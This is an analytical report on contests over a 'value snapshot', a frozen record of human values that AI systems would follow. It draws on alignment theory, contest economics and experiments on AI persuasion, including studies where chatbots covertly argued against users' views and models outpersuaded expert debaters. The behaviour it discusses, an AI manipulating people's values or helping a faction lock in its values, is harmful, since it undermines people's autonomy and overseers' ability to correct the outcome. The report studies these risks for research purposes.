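# Contests over a Snapshot of Human Values Before It Is Taken

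## What a value snapshot is and why it invites a contest

A value snapshot is a record of what people value at one date, called the cutoff, which later AI systems must treat as their reference. The record excludes any changes in people's values after the cutoff. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on what people want. Some people in that field fear that powerful AI will damage human wishes, and that an AI that faithfully follows those wishes will then follow the damaged ones.

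Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, divided this fear into accidental and deliberate corruption in a post of 16 December 2018. The post now appears at the top of the *Human-AI Safety* index page on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place.

An AI could corrupt human values by accident. Machine-learning systems often give bad answers on inputs unlike their training data, and an attacker can search for inputs that fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect human value judgments to be more robust. A helpful AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral thinking can't keep up, or invent something far more absorbing than today's video games. It might even do harm while helping someone work out what they really want, because a search for arguments they find convincing can turn up one that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

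Deliberate corruption comes from rivalry among the owners of AI systems. When many systems serve many owners, each owner gains by using AI to shift other people's values in the owner's favor, even where those people lose more than the owner gains. Dai thought the attacker would have the easier job. An attacker can check whether the target has adopted the new values, so an AI can learn the task by trial and error. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify that difference. Isolating people completely would protect them but would also stunt their moral development.

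Some who replied to Dai found the comparison with machine learning too gloomy, because people can reason explicitly, and explicit reasoning has stayed reliable in surroundings very unlike the ones humans evolved in. Dai answered that gut feeling and reasoning do check each other but can err in the same direction, and that a check that works against human persuaders may not work against much stronger ones. That dispute is unresolved, but there is plenty of evidence for the more modest premise that tools and surroundings change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gathers decades of evidence that values differ between generations, that people come to like an option more after choosing it, and that hunger changes how they weigh risk. It concludes that alignment should give up fixed targets and regulate how AI systems influence preferences over time.

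With a value snapshot, an AI could work from the values people held before they spent years with powerful AI, since those years may damage their values. Dai had suggested a related idea three days before the post on corruption. In that version, the AI's final goal would refer to idealised humans, such as copies of human minds living in a safe virtual environment. The AI would learn from real people only as a means to that goal, so it could stop relying on them if they became corrupt. A snapshot is cruder and easier to picture, because it takes actual people as they are on a certain day.

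### How a snapshot would work

In this report, the organiser is whoever sets the cutoff, the population, the questions and the method of combining answers. It could be a government, a company or an international body. The work has six steps.

1. The organiser sets the cutoff. One natural candidate is the last moment before AI far exceeds human ability, since people will by then have left an enormous written and filmed record of themselves.
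2. The organiser chooses the population, and with it a sampling frame, meaning the list or pool from which to draw the people who answer.
3. The organiser asks those people what they value, or observes it in their behaviour and writing. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers that such an exercise could pick up: passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. A snapshot presumably aims at the abstract values, but a survey answer from a tired and hungry person can carry all four.
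4. The answers go into an archive, which has to stay unaltered for as long as any AI system relies on it.
5. The organiser applies an aggregation rule, the method that turns many people's answers into one result. It might be a majority vote or something far more elaborate.
6. The organiser hands the result to a custodian, who stores it and interprets it. The interpreting matters because the record will run out. Most people alive in 2026 have no settled opinion about copying minds into computers or redesigning their grandchildren's genes, and an AI that answers to their values will have to deal with such questions anyway.

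Nobody appears to have proposed all of this in earnest, with an announced date. Several existing ideas contain pieces of it.

The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is therefore A, while his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is B. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia-style summary, starts from the people now alive, and CEV implicitly has a date because the AI has to model their minds as they are at a particular moment. But CEV does not bind people to what they wanted at that moment. Arbital contrasts it with a case that shows the weakness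 of a plain snapshot, in which ancient Greeks load their own values directly into a superintelligence, ask for glorious deaths in battle, and warp the future for everyone after them.

Alignment researchers have also informally discussed tying AI to human values as they stood just before superintelligence. One objection is that people at that date will have naive views, or none, about later technologies. A softer version lets the values the AI is tied to change as people's values change, but adds a penalty that grows with the distance from the values of the chosen date. This suggestion is tentative and does not include a way to measure that distance.

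AI developers already take small snapshots of human values in ordinary engineering, though they don't call them that. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined a common method in which developers first learn a reward model, a numerical stand-in for what a person wants, and then train an AI to score well on it. On one reading of this method, the person's preferences at the time of learning remain the target from then on. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar problem with personalised assistants, which serve the preferences they have currently inferred and so miss changes in the user or in society. These snapshots are temporary, though, because developers can always retrain.

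### Where the reward goes

Carroll and colleagues also supply the mathematics for what a freeze does. In their model a person has a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change it. A person in state θ gives each step a score, R with the subscript θ. To add up the scores over H steps, a designer has to decide whose judgment to use. One sum uses the person's state at each moment, and the other uses the starting state throughout:

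$$U_{\text{current}} = R_{\theta_0}(0) + R_{\theta_1}(1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(H-1)$$

$$U_{\text{initial}} = R_{\theta_0}(0) + R_{\theta_0}(1) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(H-1)$$

The number in brackets is the step, counted from zero, and the subscript is the state of the person judging that step. The subscript stays the same throughout the second sum.

In their example, an AI can either show a man named Bob conspiracy material or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown the material at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further showing at +100. If the AI shows him the material at each of H steps and scores each showing by his values at the time, the total is −100 + 100(H − 1). This is above zero for any run longer than two steps, so the best policy is to convert him at once and keep him converted. An AI scored on current values therefore gains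 by changing them, which is an example of Dai's accidental corruption.

If the reference is frozen at Bob's starting state, each showing lowers the AI's score by 100 whatever Bob later comes to think, so the AI doesn't show him the material, as intended. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring began, the best policy is to keep showing him the material at every step, which keeps him as he is. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

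The score of every showing now depends on Bob's state at step zero. The model has no rivals, but it is easy to add one, such as a broadcaster who profits whenever Bob watches. If the broadcaster converts Bob at step five, no term in the frozen sum changes, but converting him the day before step zero changes the score of every showing from −100 to +100. The freeze therefore removes the reward for changing Bob's values after the cutoff and creates one for changing them before it.

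That holds only for the reward that comes from moving the AI's target. Parties and advertisers will still want to change minds afterwards for their usual reasons, and anyone who missed the deadline can pressure the custodian, who decides what the record means. A freeze also doesn't stop the AI from influencing people. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learned what its user, Charlie, wanted when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

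If a whole population takes Bob's place, the broadcaster becomes a faction, meaning any group, state, company or AI system that wants the snapshot to favour its own values. The problem of deliberate corruption that Dai describes then returns, but the faction has to act before the snapshot is taken.

One of Yudkowsky's design goals for CEV in 2004 was to give people then alive no motive to fight over the "initial dynamic", the starting rules by which the AI works out what humanity wants. His argument concerns who programs what into the machine and doesn't involve a date, but a snapshot raises the same difficulty because a starting point with lasting effects is worth fighting for. He hoped that extrapolation would remove most of the motive, but he conceded that the programmers' choices would make huge differences and that he did not know whether even careful, well-meaning projects would have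 something to fight over. A commenter on Arbital's summary objected that giving every living person equal weight is an odd way to avoid conflict, because it strips influence from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, and those people are well placed to resist.

How much the winner of the contest gains depends on value lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can change it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines it more exactly for the world as a whole. Powerful actors who might have ended up with many different values before lock-in all hold values from a much smaller set afterward, and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. A lock-in need not be permanent, but it must last at least millions of years. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in in 2020 by whether anyone is able to change course. Finnveden and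 colleagues avoided that wording because it is hard to say what an AI is able to do when its makers built it to dislike certain changes. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision from a settlement that a society reached after long thought.

A snapshot becomes a lock-in if the AI systems that follow it hold so much power that nobody can make them follow anything else. Otherwise, a government could reopen the record or switch the systems off.

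### Persuasion and capture

Trying to change people's minds before a cutoff is not wrong in itself. Suppose an animal-welfare group learns that a snapshot will close in two years and spends that time arguing in public that animals deserve more weight. Opponents answer the arguments. Some people change their minds and say so when the organiser asks. The snapshot then records a real change in what people value, brought about by open persuasion.

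Capture means gaining control over the snapshot's content other than by openly persuading people. Yudkowsky described a clear case that he called gerrymandering, where nobody's mind changes. The designers run one acceptable method of extrapolation, dislike the result, and try other acceptable methods until one suits them. He would allow a team three tries, which he put at 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three), but thought it should be extremely reluctant to try sixteen, or four bits.

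Many real cases will be harder to classify. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a related distinction for single users between "legitimate" changes in moral preference, which an AI should follow, and "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. A change that leaves someone with well-formed preferences is legitimate, and telling the two kinds apart requires knowing what caused the change. Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. If Bob's story is retold with different content but the same numbers, the AI's influence on him can look welcome. An auditor who has only people's answers from before and after therefore cannot tell whether a faction persuaded them or influenced them in some other way.

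The most awkward case is an AI that persuades people with arguments that are wrong but nearly irresistible, and hides nothing about what it is doing. This looks like open persuasion, but it is exactly what Dai feared, so a definition based on openness does not settle the case.

### Direct evidence and analogy

No one has announced a cutoff, so no one has been able to observe a contest over one. The direct evidence is therefore mostly theoretical. Models like the one with Bob show what follows from a fixed reference, but Bob has only two possible states, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict between those states depends on the numbers they chose.

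The data used to train present AI systems is a closer comparison to a value snapshot. Companies already collect text and human ratings to shape how their models behave, and outsiders already have reasons to tamper with both. Unlike a snapshot, however, this data has no final cutoff, because a developer who finds bad data can collect more next year.

Elections, censuses and shareholder votes are analogous to a value snapshot. Each counts whoever qualifies on a fixed day, which gives people a reason to act beforehand. They are good evidence of how people will try to influence a snapshot, but much weaker evidence of how hard they will try, because the loser of an election can run again and censuses are repeated, while a snapshot that works as its supporters intend happens once.

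## How permanence changes what rivals will spend

How much a faction will spend before the cutoff depends on what winning is worth to it. Economists usually study such fights with a model called the Tullock contest, which Gordon Tullock devised to analyse lobbying for government privileges. They call the prize a rent. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson et al., 2022) defines rent dissipation as the total cost of the fight relative to the size of the prize.

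Suppose two factions want the same prize, worth V to each. One spends x and the other spends y, and neither gets its money back. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so the first faction can expect to gain

$$\frac{x}{x+y}\,V - x$$

One more unit of spending raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)². The faction keeps adding units until the last one gains only what it costs:

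$$\frac{y}{(x+y)^2}\,V = 1$$

The second faction faces the same condition with x and y swapped, so the two spend equal amounts. Setting y = x gives x = V/4, so together they spend half the prize. Each still has an even chance of winning, as it would if both had spent a single dollar. This waste grows with the number of rivals. Together, n equal factions spend (n − 1)/n of the prize, which is nine-tenths when there are ten.

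Suppose that having AI systems follow its values is worth 10 units a year to a faction, and that the faction discounts the future at 3% a year. A settlement that lasts four years is worth about 37 today, and the two sides together spend about 19 on winning it. A permanent settlement is worth 10/0.03, or about 333, and they spend about 167, nine times as much on a single contest.

But the four-year settlement runs out, so the factions have to fight again every four years, spending about 19 each time. Discounted to the present, their spending on all the fights adds up to 167, the same as for the permanent settlement. In this model, permanence moves all the spending to the years before the cutoff without increasing its discounted total.

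Aidt and Hillman (2008), in *Enduring Rents*, proved a more general version. In their model, the winner keeps the prize from one period to the next with some fixed probability, and a new contest follows whenever the winner loses it. Total discounted spending is the same for every probability, but the probability affects who bears it. If the winner is certain to keep the prize, the people alive at the first contest bear all the spending, and abolishing the prize later recovers none of it.

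The result depends on spending rising in proportion to the prize. Aidt and Hillman show that it fails under other rules for turning money into chances of winning. Spending can then rise faster or more slowly than the prize. A faction might never build a television network for a prize of 37 but think it worthwhile for 333, in which case permanence makes the contest more expensive. Or the airtime and attention available before the cutoff may be limited, so spending would grow more slowly than the prize.

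### Patience, budgets and exclusion

Patience enlarges the fight even under the simple rule. The table repeats the example with a faction that discounts at only 1%.

| Discount rate and length of settlement | Value of one win | Spending on the first contest | Discounted spending on all contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, four years | 37 | 19 | 167 |
| 3%, permanent | 333 | 167 | 167 |
| 1%, four years | 39 | 20 | 500 |
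| 1%, permanent | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

Lowering the discount rate hardly affects spending on the first four-year contest but triples spending on the permanent one. At a rate of 3%, about 95% of the value of a permanent win comes from its first hundred years, so a faction with this ordinary financial discount rate would pay almost as much for a century of control as for the millions of years that Finnveden and colleagues had in mind. At 0.1%, the first century accounts for less than a tenth of the value. A faction that doesn't discount at all, and always wants more of the same thing, faces an infinite prize and would spend everything it has.

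If only one side is patient, permanence helps that side. Suppose one faction discounts at 1% and its rival at 3%. In a four-year contest, the prize is worth 39 to the first and 37 to the second, so their chances are nearly equal. In the permanent contest, it is worth 1,000 and 333, so the patient side spends three times as much as its rival and wins three times out of four. Patient groups also have a slower route to influence. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that people who care about the distant future may save more and eventually control more of the world's wealth. An early lock-in would leave no time for that, which gives them another reason to fight before the cutoff.

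Unequal budgets affect who wins more than how much the two sides spend. Suppose both factions discount at 3%, but one can raise only 20 before the cutoff. It can easily afford a four-year contest, in which each side spends about 9 and has an even chance of winning. In the permanent contest it would want to spend 83 but has only 20. Its rival then does best by spending about 62, which gives the rival roughly a 75% chance of winning permanently. The inequality alone reduces total spending from 167 to 82. Spending would rise again if the poorer faction found a wealthy backer or borrowed against the prospect of victory. In a series of contests, it could also have raised more money after a defeat.

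A more serious danger is that permanence makes factions fight when they could have settled. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, modelled two rivals who can divide a prize peacefully in every period but must keep paying for weapons to protect their shares. Open conflict destroys part of the prize once. It also removes the loser for good, so the winner takes everything afterwards and can stop arming. If the prize is Y, conflict destroys D of it, the two sides pay e₁ and e₂ for arms in each period, and p is the chance that the game goes on for another period, then conflict pays when

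$$p > \frac{D}{e_1 + e_2 + D}$$

A longer future makes peace more expensive, because the arms bills keep coming, while the damage from conflict happens only once.

They tested this on 72 students with a prize of 100, arms costs of 30 each and damage of 30, which puts the threshold at one-third. Students chose conflict 27% of the time in games certain to end after one round, 63% when each round had an even chance of leading to another, and 66% when the chance was three in four. Peace required both students in a pair to choose it, and the share of pairs that reached it fell from 51% to 13% and then 8%.

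In a contest over a snapshot, endless campaigning is the equivalent of arms spending, and a record that nobody can reopen is the equivalent of exclusion. The comparison holds only if the rivals cannot reliably agree to stop campaigning. A freeze that gave both a secure share would end the spending just as a victory would.

Factions that expect to decline have a further reason to fight early. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) describes an experiment in which one player proposed a division of a prize and the other could accept it or force a costly lottery for permanent ownership. The second player had a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 30% chance in later rounds. Once players had some practice, they rejected 51% of first offers when another round was unlikely and 63% when it was likely. The gap could be due to chance (p = .08), though it was wider among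 offers of at least half the prize (45% against 61%). A religious movement with ageing members is in a similar position if it expects to have fewer followers in every later count.

### Why a lasting agreement is hard to reach

In the Tullock contest, two equal factions that fight over a permanent prize of 333 each win 167 on average and spend 83, which leaves each with about 83, a quarter of the prize. An even split would give each of them 167. Settling looks easy because any division that gives both sides more than a quarter is better for both than fighting, provided that the prize can be divided and each side trusts the other to keep to the deal.

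There are many such divisions, and each side prefers a different one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that states which want to cooperate must first agree on a deal and then make each other keep it. Scholars had mostly studied enforcement, where a long future helps because a state that expects to deal with its partners for decades has more to lose by cheating. Fearon showed that a long future can also make it harder to agree on a deal.

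His model has two possible deals, one better for each side. Both sides lose something every year that they have no deal, and each waits for the other to give in. Let g be the yearly difference between a side's better and worse deal, c₁ and c₂ the yearly costs of having no deal, and r the discount rate, with the yearly benefit that the two sides share set at 1. If the dispute isn't settled at once, the average wait is

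$$\frac{g}{r\,(1 + c_1 + c_2 - g)}$$

In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 1 a year more than the worse one, each side loses 5 a year without a deal, and both discount the future at 10% a year. The average wait for a deal is then one year. In the same formula, a 3% rate makes the wait more than three years, and a 1% rate makes it ten. Patient states, which have lower discount rates, gain more in total from the better deal and lose less by giving in tomorrow instead of today. A longer expected agreement has the same effect as more patience, so a deal that will soon lapse is easier to reach.

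The historical evidence is rough, as Fearon acknowledges, because nobody can directly measure how much leaders discount the future. States quickly agree on joint action to steady a currency, an effort that lasts only weeks, while border disputes and civil wars often drag on for years. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued against giving up America's advantage in the arms race for little in return, because he expected the Soviet economy to weaken first under the strain. Each of these cases has other explanations, including distrust.

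Deadlines sometimes break such a standoff. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, countries made their main concessions only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let several such deadlines pass. A cutoff that everyone believed in might also produce a late bargain among factions. But when a trade round fails, the old tariffs stay in place, whereas an organiser might take the snapshot even if the factions had agreed on nothing. If the snapshot did need everyone's consent, a faction that was content with no snapshot could hold out longest and demand the most. Fearon finds this in a version of the model where neither side knows how much delay hurts the other.

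His result depends heavily on the assumption that only two deals are possible. When the sides can offer anything in between and know each other's costs, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. When they don't know each other's costs, the models can predict either immediate agreement or delay. Having more than two parties may also speed agreement, since the others can threaten to go ahead without a holdout. France and Germany made this threat to Britain during the 1980s talks on the Single European Act. A small faction that the rest could leave out of a snapshot would have good reason to settle early.

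### Free-riding, doubt and trade

Most factions consist of many people with separate budgets, and each has a reason to let the others pay. If a snapshot favours a movement's values, every member benefits, including those who gave nothing. Suppose a faction has 100 members, each of whom gains a hundredth of the 333, or about 3.3, and each decides alone what to give. Each member stops giving when spending another unit would add less than one unit to their own expected gain, so the whole faction spends only what one person would spend to win a prize of 3.3. Two such factions would together spend less than 2, compared with 167 for two united ones. *The social cost of contestable benefits* (2017) fits this reasoning, as it argues that losses from fights over privileges are smaller in rich democracies because groups with collective objectives usually do the fighting.

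Free-riding reduces total spending on the contest but also makes it more lopsided. A company or an AI system that valued the prize at the full 333, and could spend its budget as it liked, would beat the faction of 100 about 99 times in 100 while spending little more than 3. Real movements do better than this calculation suggests, because churches and unions collect dues and many people give to causes without working out what they will get back. States can also raise money through taxes. Still, large and loosely organised groups are the most likely to spend too little on a permanent prize.

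Factions also spend less if they doubt the freeze will last, whatever the technology turns out to allow. If they think there is a 5% chance each year that the snapshot will stop binding AI systems, a win is worth 10/(0.03 + 0.05), or 125, and spending on the first contest is about 63 instead of 167. An expiry date would lower first-round spending for the same reason. If the factions fight again each time a snapshot fails, the discounted total returns to 167, as Aidt and Hillman's result implies. The total stays at 63 only if nobody takes another snapshot after the first one fails.

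Doubt can also prevent a settlement, because in Fearon's model nobody bargains seriously over a deal that neither side expects to last. His example is arms control in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory and American officials used the talks largely for propaganda. Once satellites made it possible to count missiles, the two sides bargained hard over the numbers. A more credible freeze would therefore raise the stakes of the contest, but it might also make factions willing to negotiate.

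Rivals who want different things may have little to fight over. Forethought imagines a future in which most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing in the universe as possible. If the majority took our galaxy and the minority took all the other reachable ones, each group would get nearly everything it hoped for. Groups may also share the same resources. If one values bliss and another wisdom, they could build a society whose members have both. If such a bargain gave two factions in the example 90% of what each wanted, each would have 300, compared with the 83 it could expect from fighting.

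Such bargains work least well between groups that are patient and always want more, which are also the groups that spend most on a permanent prize. Each has a very specific idea of the best use for every resource, so they can offer each other little beyond splitting the resources between them. Similar values don't necessarily help. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, and each would probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment.

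Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who does. Forethought thinks that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value, but says it has not studied the problem closely.

Timing is another obstacle. Forethought expects much of this trade to rely on superintelligent AI, which could draft contracts that nobody can break and find bargains that people would miss. A snapshot taken just before AI far exceeds human ability would come too early for that help, so factions would have to rely on ordinary promises. They could still trade afterwards if the losers kept some resources. But if the snapshot let a majority decide everything, the majority could ban whatever the minority valued most, and the minority would have nothing left to trade.

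## Shifting opinion before the cutoff

A freeze can turn a passing change of opinion into a lasting one. Suppose 48% of people hold a view, a campaign adds 4 points, and the effect halves every week after the campaign ends. If the cutoff comes w weeks later, the snapshot records support, in per cent, of

$$48 + \frac{4}{2^{w}}$$

A campaign that ends on the eve of the cutoff produces a recorded majority of 52% for its view. Four weeks later, only 48.25% of people still hold that view, but AI systems continue to treat it as the majority view. If the campaign had ended a week before the cutoff, the record would have shown a tie.

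The faction therefore does best to run its whole campaign just before the cutoff. If it splits the campaign into four weekly pushes worth one point each, with the last on the eve of the cutoff, the effects remaining at the cutoff total 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or just under 1.9 points, and the view falls short of a majority.

A freeze also means the faction has to win those 4 points only once. In ordinary politics, it would have to replace 2 of them every week to keep all 4, which over a year takes as much persuasion as 26 campaigns of the original size.

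If both sides know the cutoff date, both will hold money back for the last days. *Dynamic Campaign Spending* (Acharya, Grillo and colleagues, 2019) models two candidates who each decide when to spend a fixed budget while popularity drifts back to its usual level. They spend in proportion to their budgets throughout, so a candidate with twice the money spends twice as much in the last week, and timing favours neither side. A late surge helps a faction that has more money, or one whose rival did not expect the cutoff so soon.

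### How fast persuasion fades

If anything, the effects of political advertising fade faster than by half each week. Acharya and colleagues estimated from spending in American elections between 2000 and 2014 that a lead in popularity loses well over half its size each week.

Experimental evidence also suggests that campaign advertising shifts opinion only briefly. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues worked with Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign in early 2006. They randomised when his television advertisements began in 18 media markets and how often they ran, while pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, Perry's standing rose by 4.73 points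 in the weeks when the advertisements aired, but they had effectively no effect on opinion the following week (−0.17 points).

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, found that the effect of campaign advertising in the 2000 presidential race had a half-life of about four days, with a small remainder that lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor and Congress, the half-life was one to two days, and they could detect no lasting effect. They explain that most people, when asked their opinion, build it from whatever they can remember at that moment, while a minority judge each message as it arrives and keep that judgement after forgetting the message. They also compared advertising with county election results and found that the short-lived effects carried over into actual votes. People vote on opinions they would not have held a week later, and they would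 presumably answer an organiser's questions the same way.

Changes in people's views on issues can fade just as fast as changes in their views on candidates. *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2021) describes an experiment that exposed 31,404 voters to three weeks of interest-group advertisements about immigration or transgender rights. Three of the advertisements hardly moved opinion, and the effect of the fourth decayed within a day. By contrast, *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports two experiments in which opinion pieces moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted at least a month. A faction with a good written argument may therefore not need to wait until just before the snapshot to publish it.

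The example may also be too generous in allowing a late campaign 4 points. According to Mother Jones, Kalla and Broockman found in field experiments on American elections that advertising a few months ahead works but wears off by election day, while advertising in the last two months has a minuscule effect. By then most voters have heard plenty from both parties. A late campaign before a snapshot might have more effect on questions such as copying minds into computers, because most people haven't heard any campaigning on them.

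### What AI persuasion achieves

Unlike an advertisement, an AI system can answer each person's objections. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models in two survey experiments (N = 19,145) and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In an earlier experiment that Smithsonian Magazine describes, Trump supporters who chatted for about six minutes with a pro-Harris bot moved almost four points towards her.

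Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with expert human persuaders. In three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A fourth experiment tested persuasion to give to charity. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best could win £1,000. Debaters moved ratings by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the charity experiment, for each £1 that participants could give, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence and canvassers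 raised them by 7 pence.

Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not measurably improve the debaters. The gap closed only when the researchers slowed the AI to human typing speed and cut its replies from 294 words to about 55. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all human and AI persuaders, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

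In September 2026 the researchers went back to 2,782 of the participants in the policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If the AI's effect had faded at a steady rate over ten months, it would have halved about every three and a half months, and a conversation held four weeks before a cutoff would keep more than four-fifths of its effect. But the researchers measured the effect only twice, so most of the loss may have come in the first few weeks.

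Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have a long political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who used a chatbot mainly for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting to know it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

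The covert campaign moved opinion on paying everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, although a more sensitive index of three questions did show a small effect. Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point shift immediately after the conversation, so it is useful for estimating the effect of persuasion just before a cutoff but provides little evidence about the following month. In a side test, their chatbot praised social media to people who had been asked to discuss it, and 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

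The covert campaign failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics. Users who did see one changed their views only slightly, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

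A faction's main difficulty is getting people to have the conversation. If each conversation shifts opinion by 21 points, raising support for a view from 48% to 52% means reaching about 19% of the population, or 37% of those who disagree, shortly before the cutoff. The number could well be higher, since opponents of basic income moved only about half as far as its supporters. Few people would volunteer. In the last week of September 2026, with congressional elections approaching, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting. An organiser could accidentally remove this obstacle by letting people consult a chatbot while they answer the questions. Everyone could then have the conversation, and its effect would have no time to fade.

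The experiments above concern policies, candidates or donations. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied moral judgments, which are closer to what a snapshot would record. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency where the rating was high and for strictness where it was low, without revealing its purpose. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and the low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Two weeks later, they stood at 6.8 and 4.7. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, but Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled this out as the explanation. However, the sample is small and young, and a judgment about one manager is still much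 more specific than an abstract value such as fairness.

### Attack, defence and simple values

Dai argues that attack is easier than defence, partly because attackers can measure their success. The experiments support that part of the argument, because every experiment scores each conversation, and a developer needs such scores to train a better persuader. This is partly why the UK AI Security Institute, where several of Hackenburg's team work, withholds most of the transcripts.

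Participants were also poor at detecting false claims. Whether they thought the persuader had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with how many of the persuader's claims were false.

But defence took less effort than Dai's argument implies. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) briefly warned some participants, before they talked to a persuasive AI, that developers and users can instruct such systems to persuade and that the systems may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in people's views by about 48%. If a warning cut the 21 points by the same proportion, the faction in the example would have to reach about 70% of its opponents instead of 37%.

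The warning works without solving Dai's problem of telling manipulation from useful information. It makes people more resistant to whatever the AI argues, and Orchinik and Rand leave open whether it would also weaken accurate or beneficial persuasion. A population that resists every argument before a cutoff is safe from manipulation but also learns nothing, a milder version of the isolation Dai warned against.

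Covert attackers also risk detection, because a chatbot can persuade only through what it writes, and outsiders can read that. Velez and colleagues suggest regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers have become more political. Even their restrained campaign made users slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Dai had far stronger systems in mind, so results from 2026 can't settle whether he was right about them.

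The experiments also don't show what happens when both sides have the same AI. Their arguments might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the companies that supply the models, because they decide which positions a model will argue for. Before a cutoff, such a company would itself be a faction in the contest.

Dai's other asymmetry concerns what the attackers want. He thought that AIs with simple goals, or with owners who believe their own values are simple, would have a substantial advantage over AIs that serve people with complicated and uncertain values, both in changing other people's values and in protecting their own. He gave little argument for this, but one reason is that someone who wants every answer to be "yes" can tell at once whether a conversation worked, while someone who is unsure what is right can't easily tell whether a change of mind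 is damage or progress.

Nobody has tested this directly. In the experiments, every persuader had one assigned position to push, so all of them behaved like actors with simple goals. Two findings are indirectly relevant. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so a faction that doesn't care about honesty has more material to use, though such a faction need not have simple values. In the basic income experiment, people whose views were further from the middle of the scale changed them somewhat less in the open conversation. That fits Dai's idea that firm believers are better protected, but the result depends on how the researchers ran the analysis.

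### Separating campaigning from manipulation

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued for separating deliberation from competition, so that people can become who they want to be instead of whoever can win. In his example, Alice and Bob have AI systems compete for them, earning money and keeping them safe, while they work out what they want at their own pace. Persuasion makes this difficult because it is part of both deliberation and competition. Alice learns by talking to Bob, but Bob can use the same conversation to win her over to his side. Christiano has no clean solution and expects the separation to be messy. A snapshot with an announced cutoff makes it even harder, because people are then competing over the very conclusions they reach by that date.

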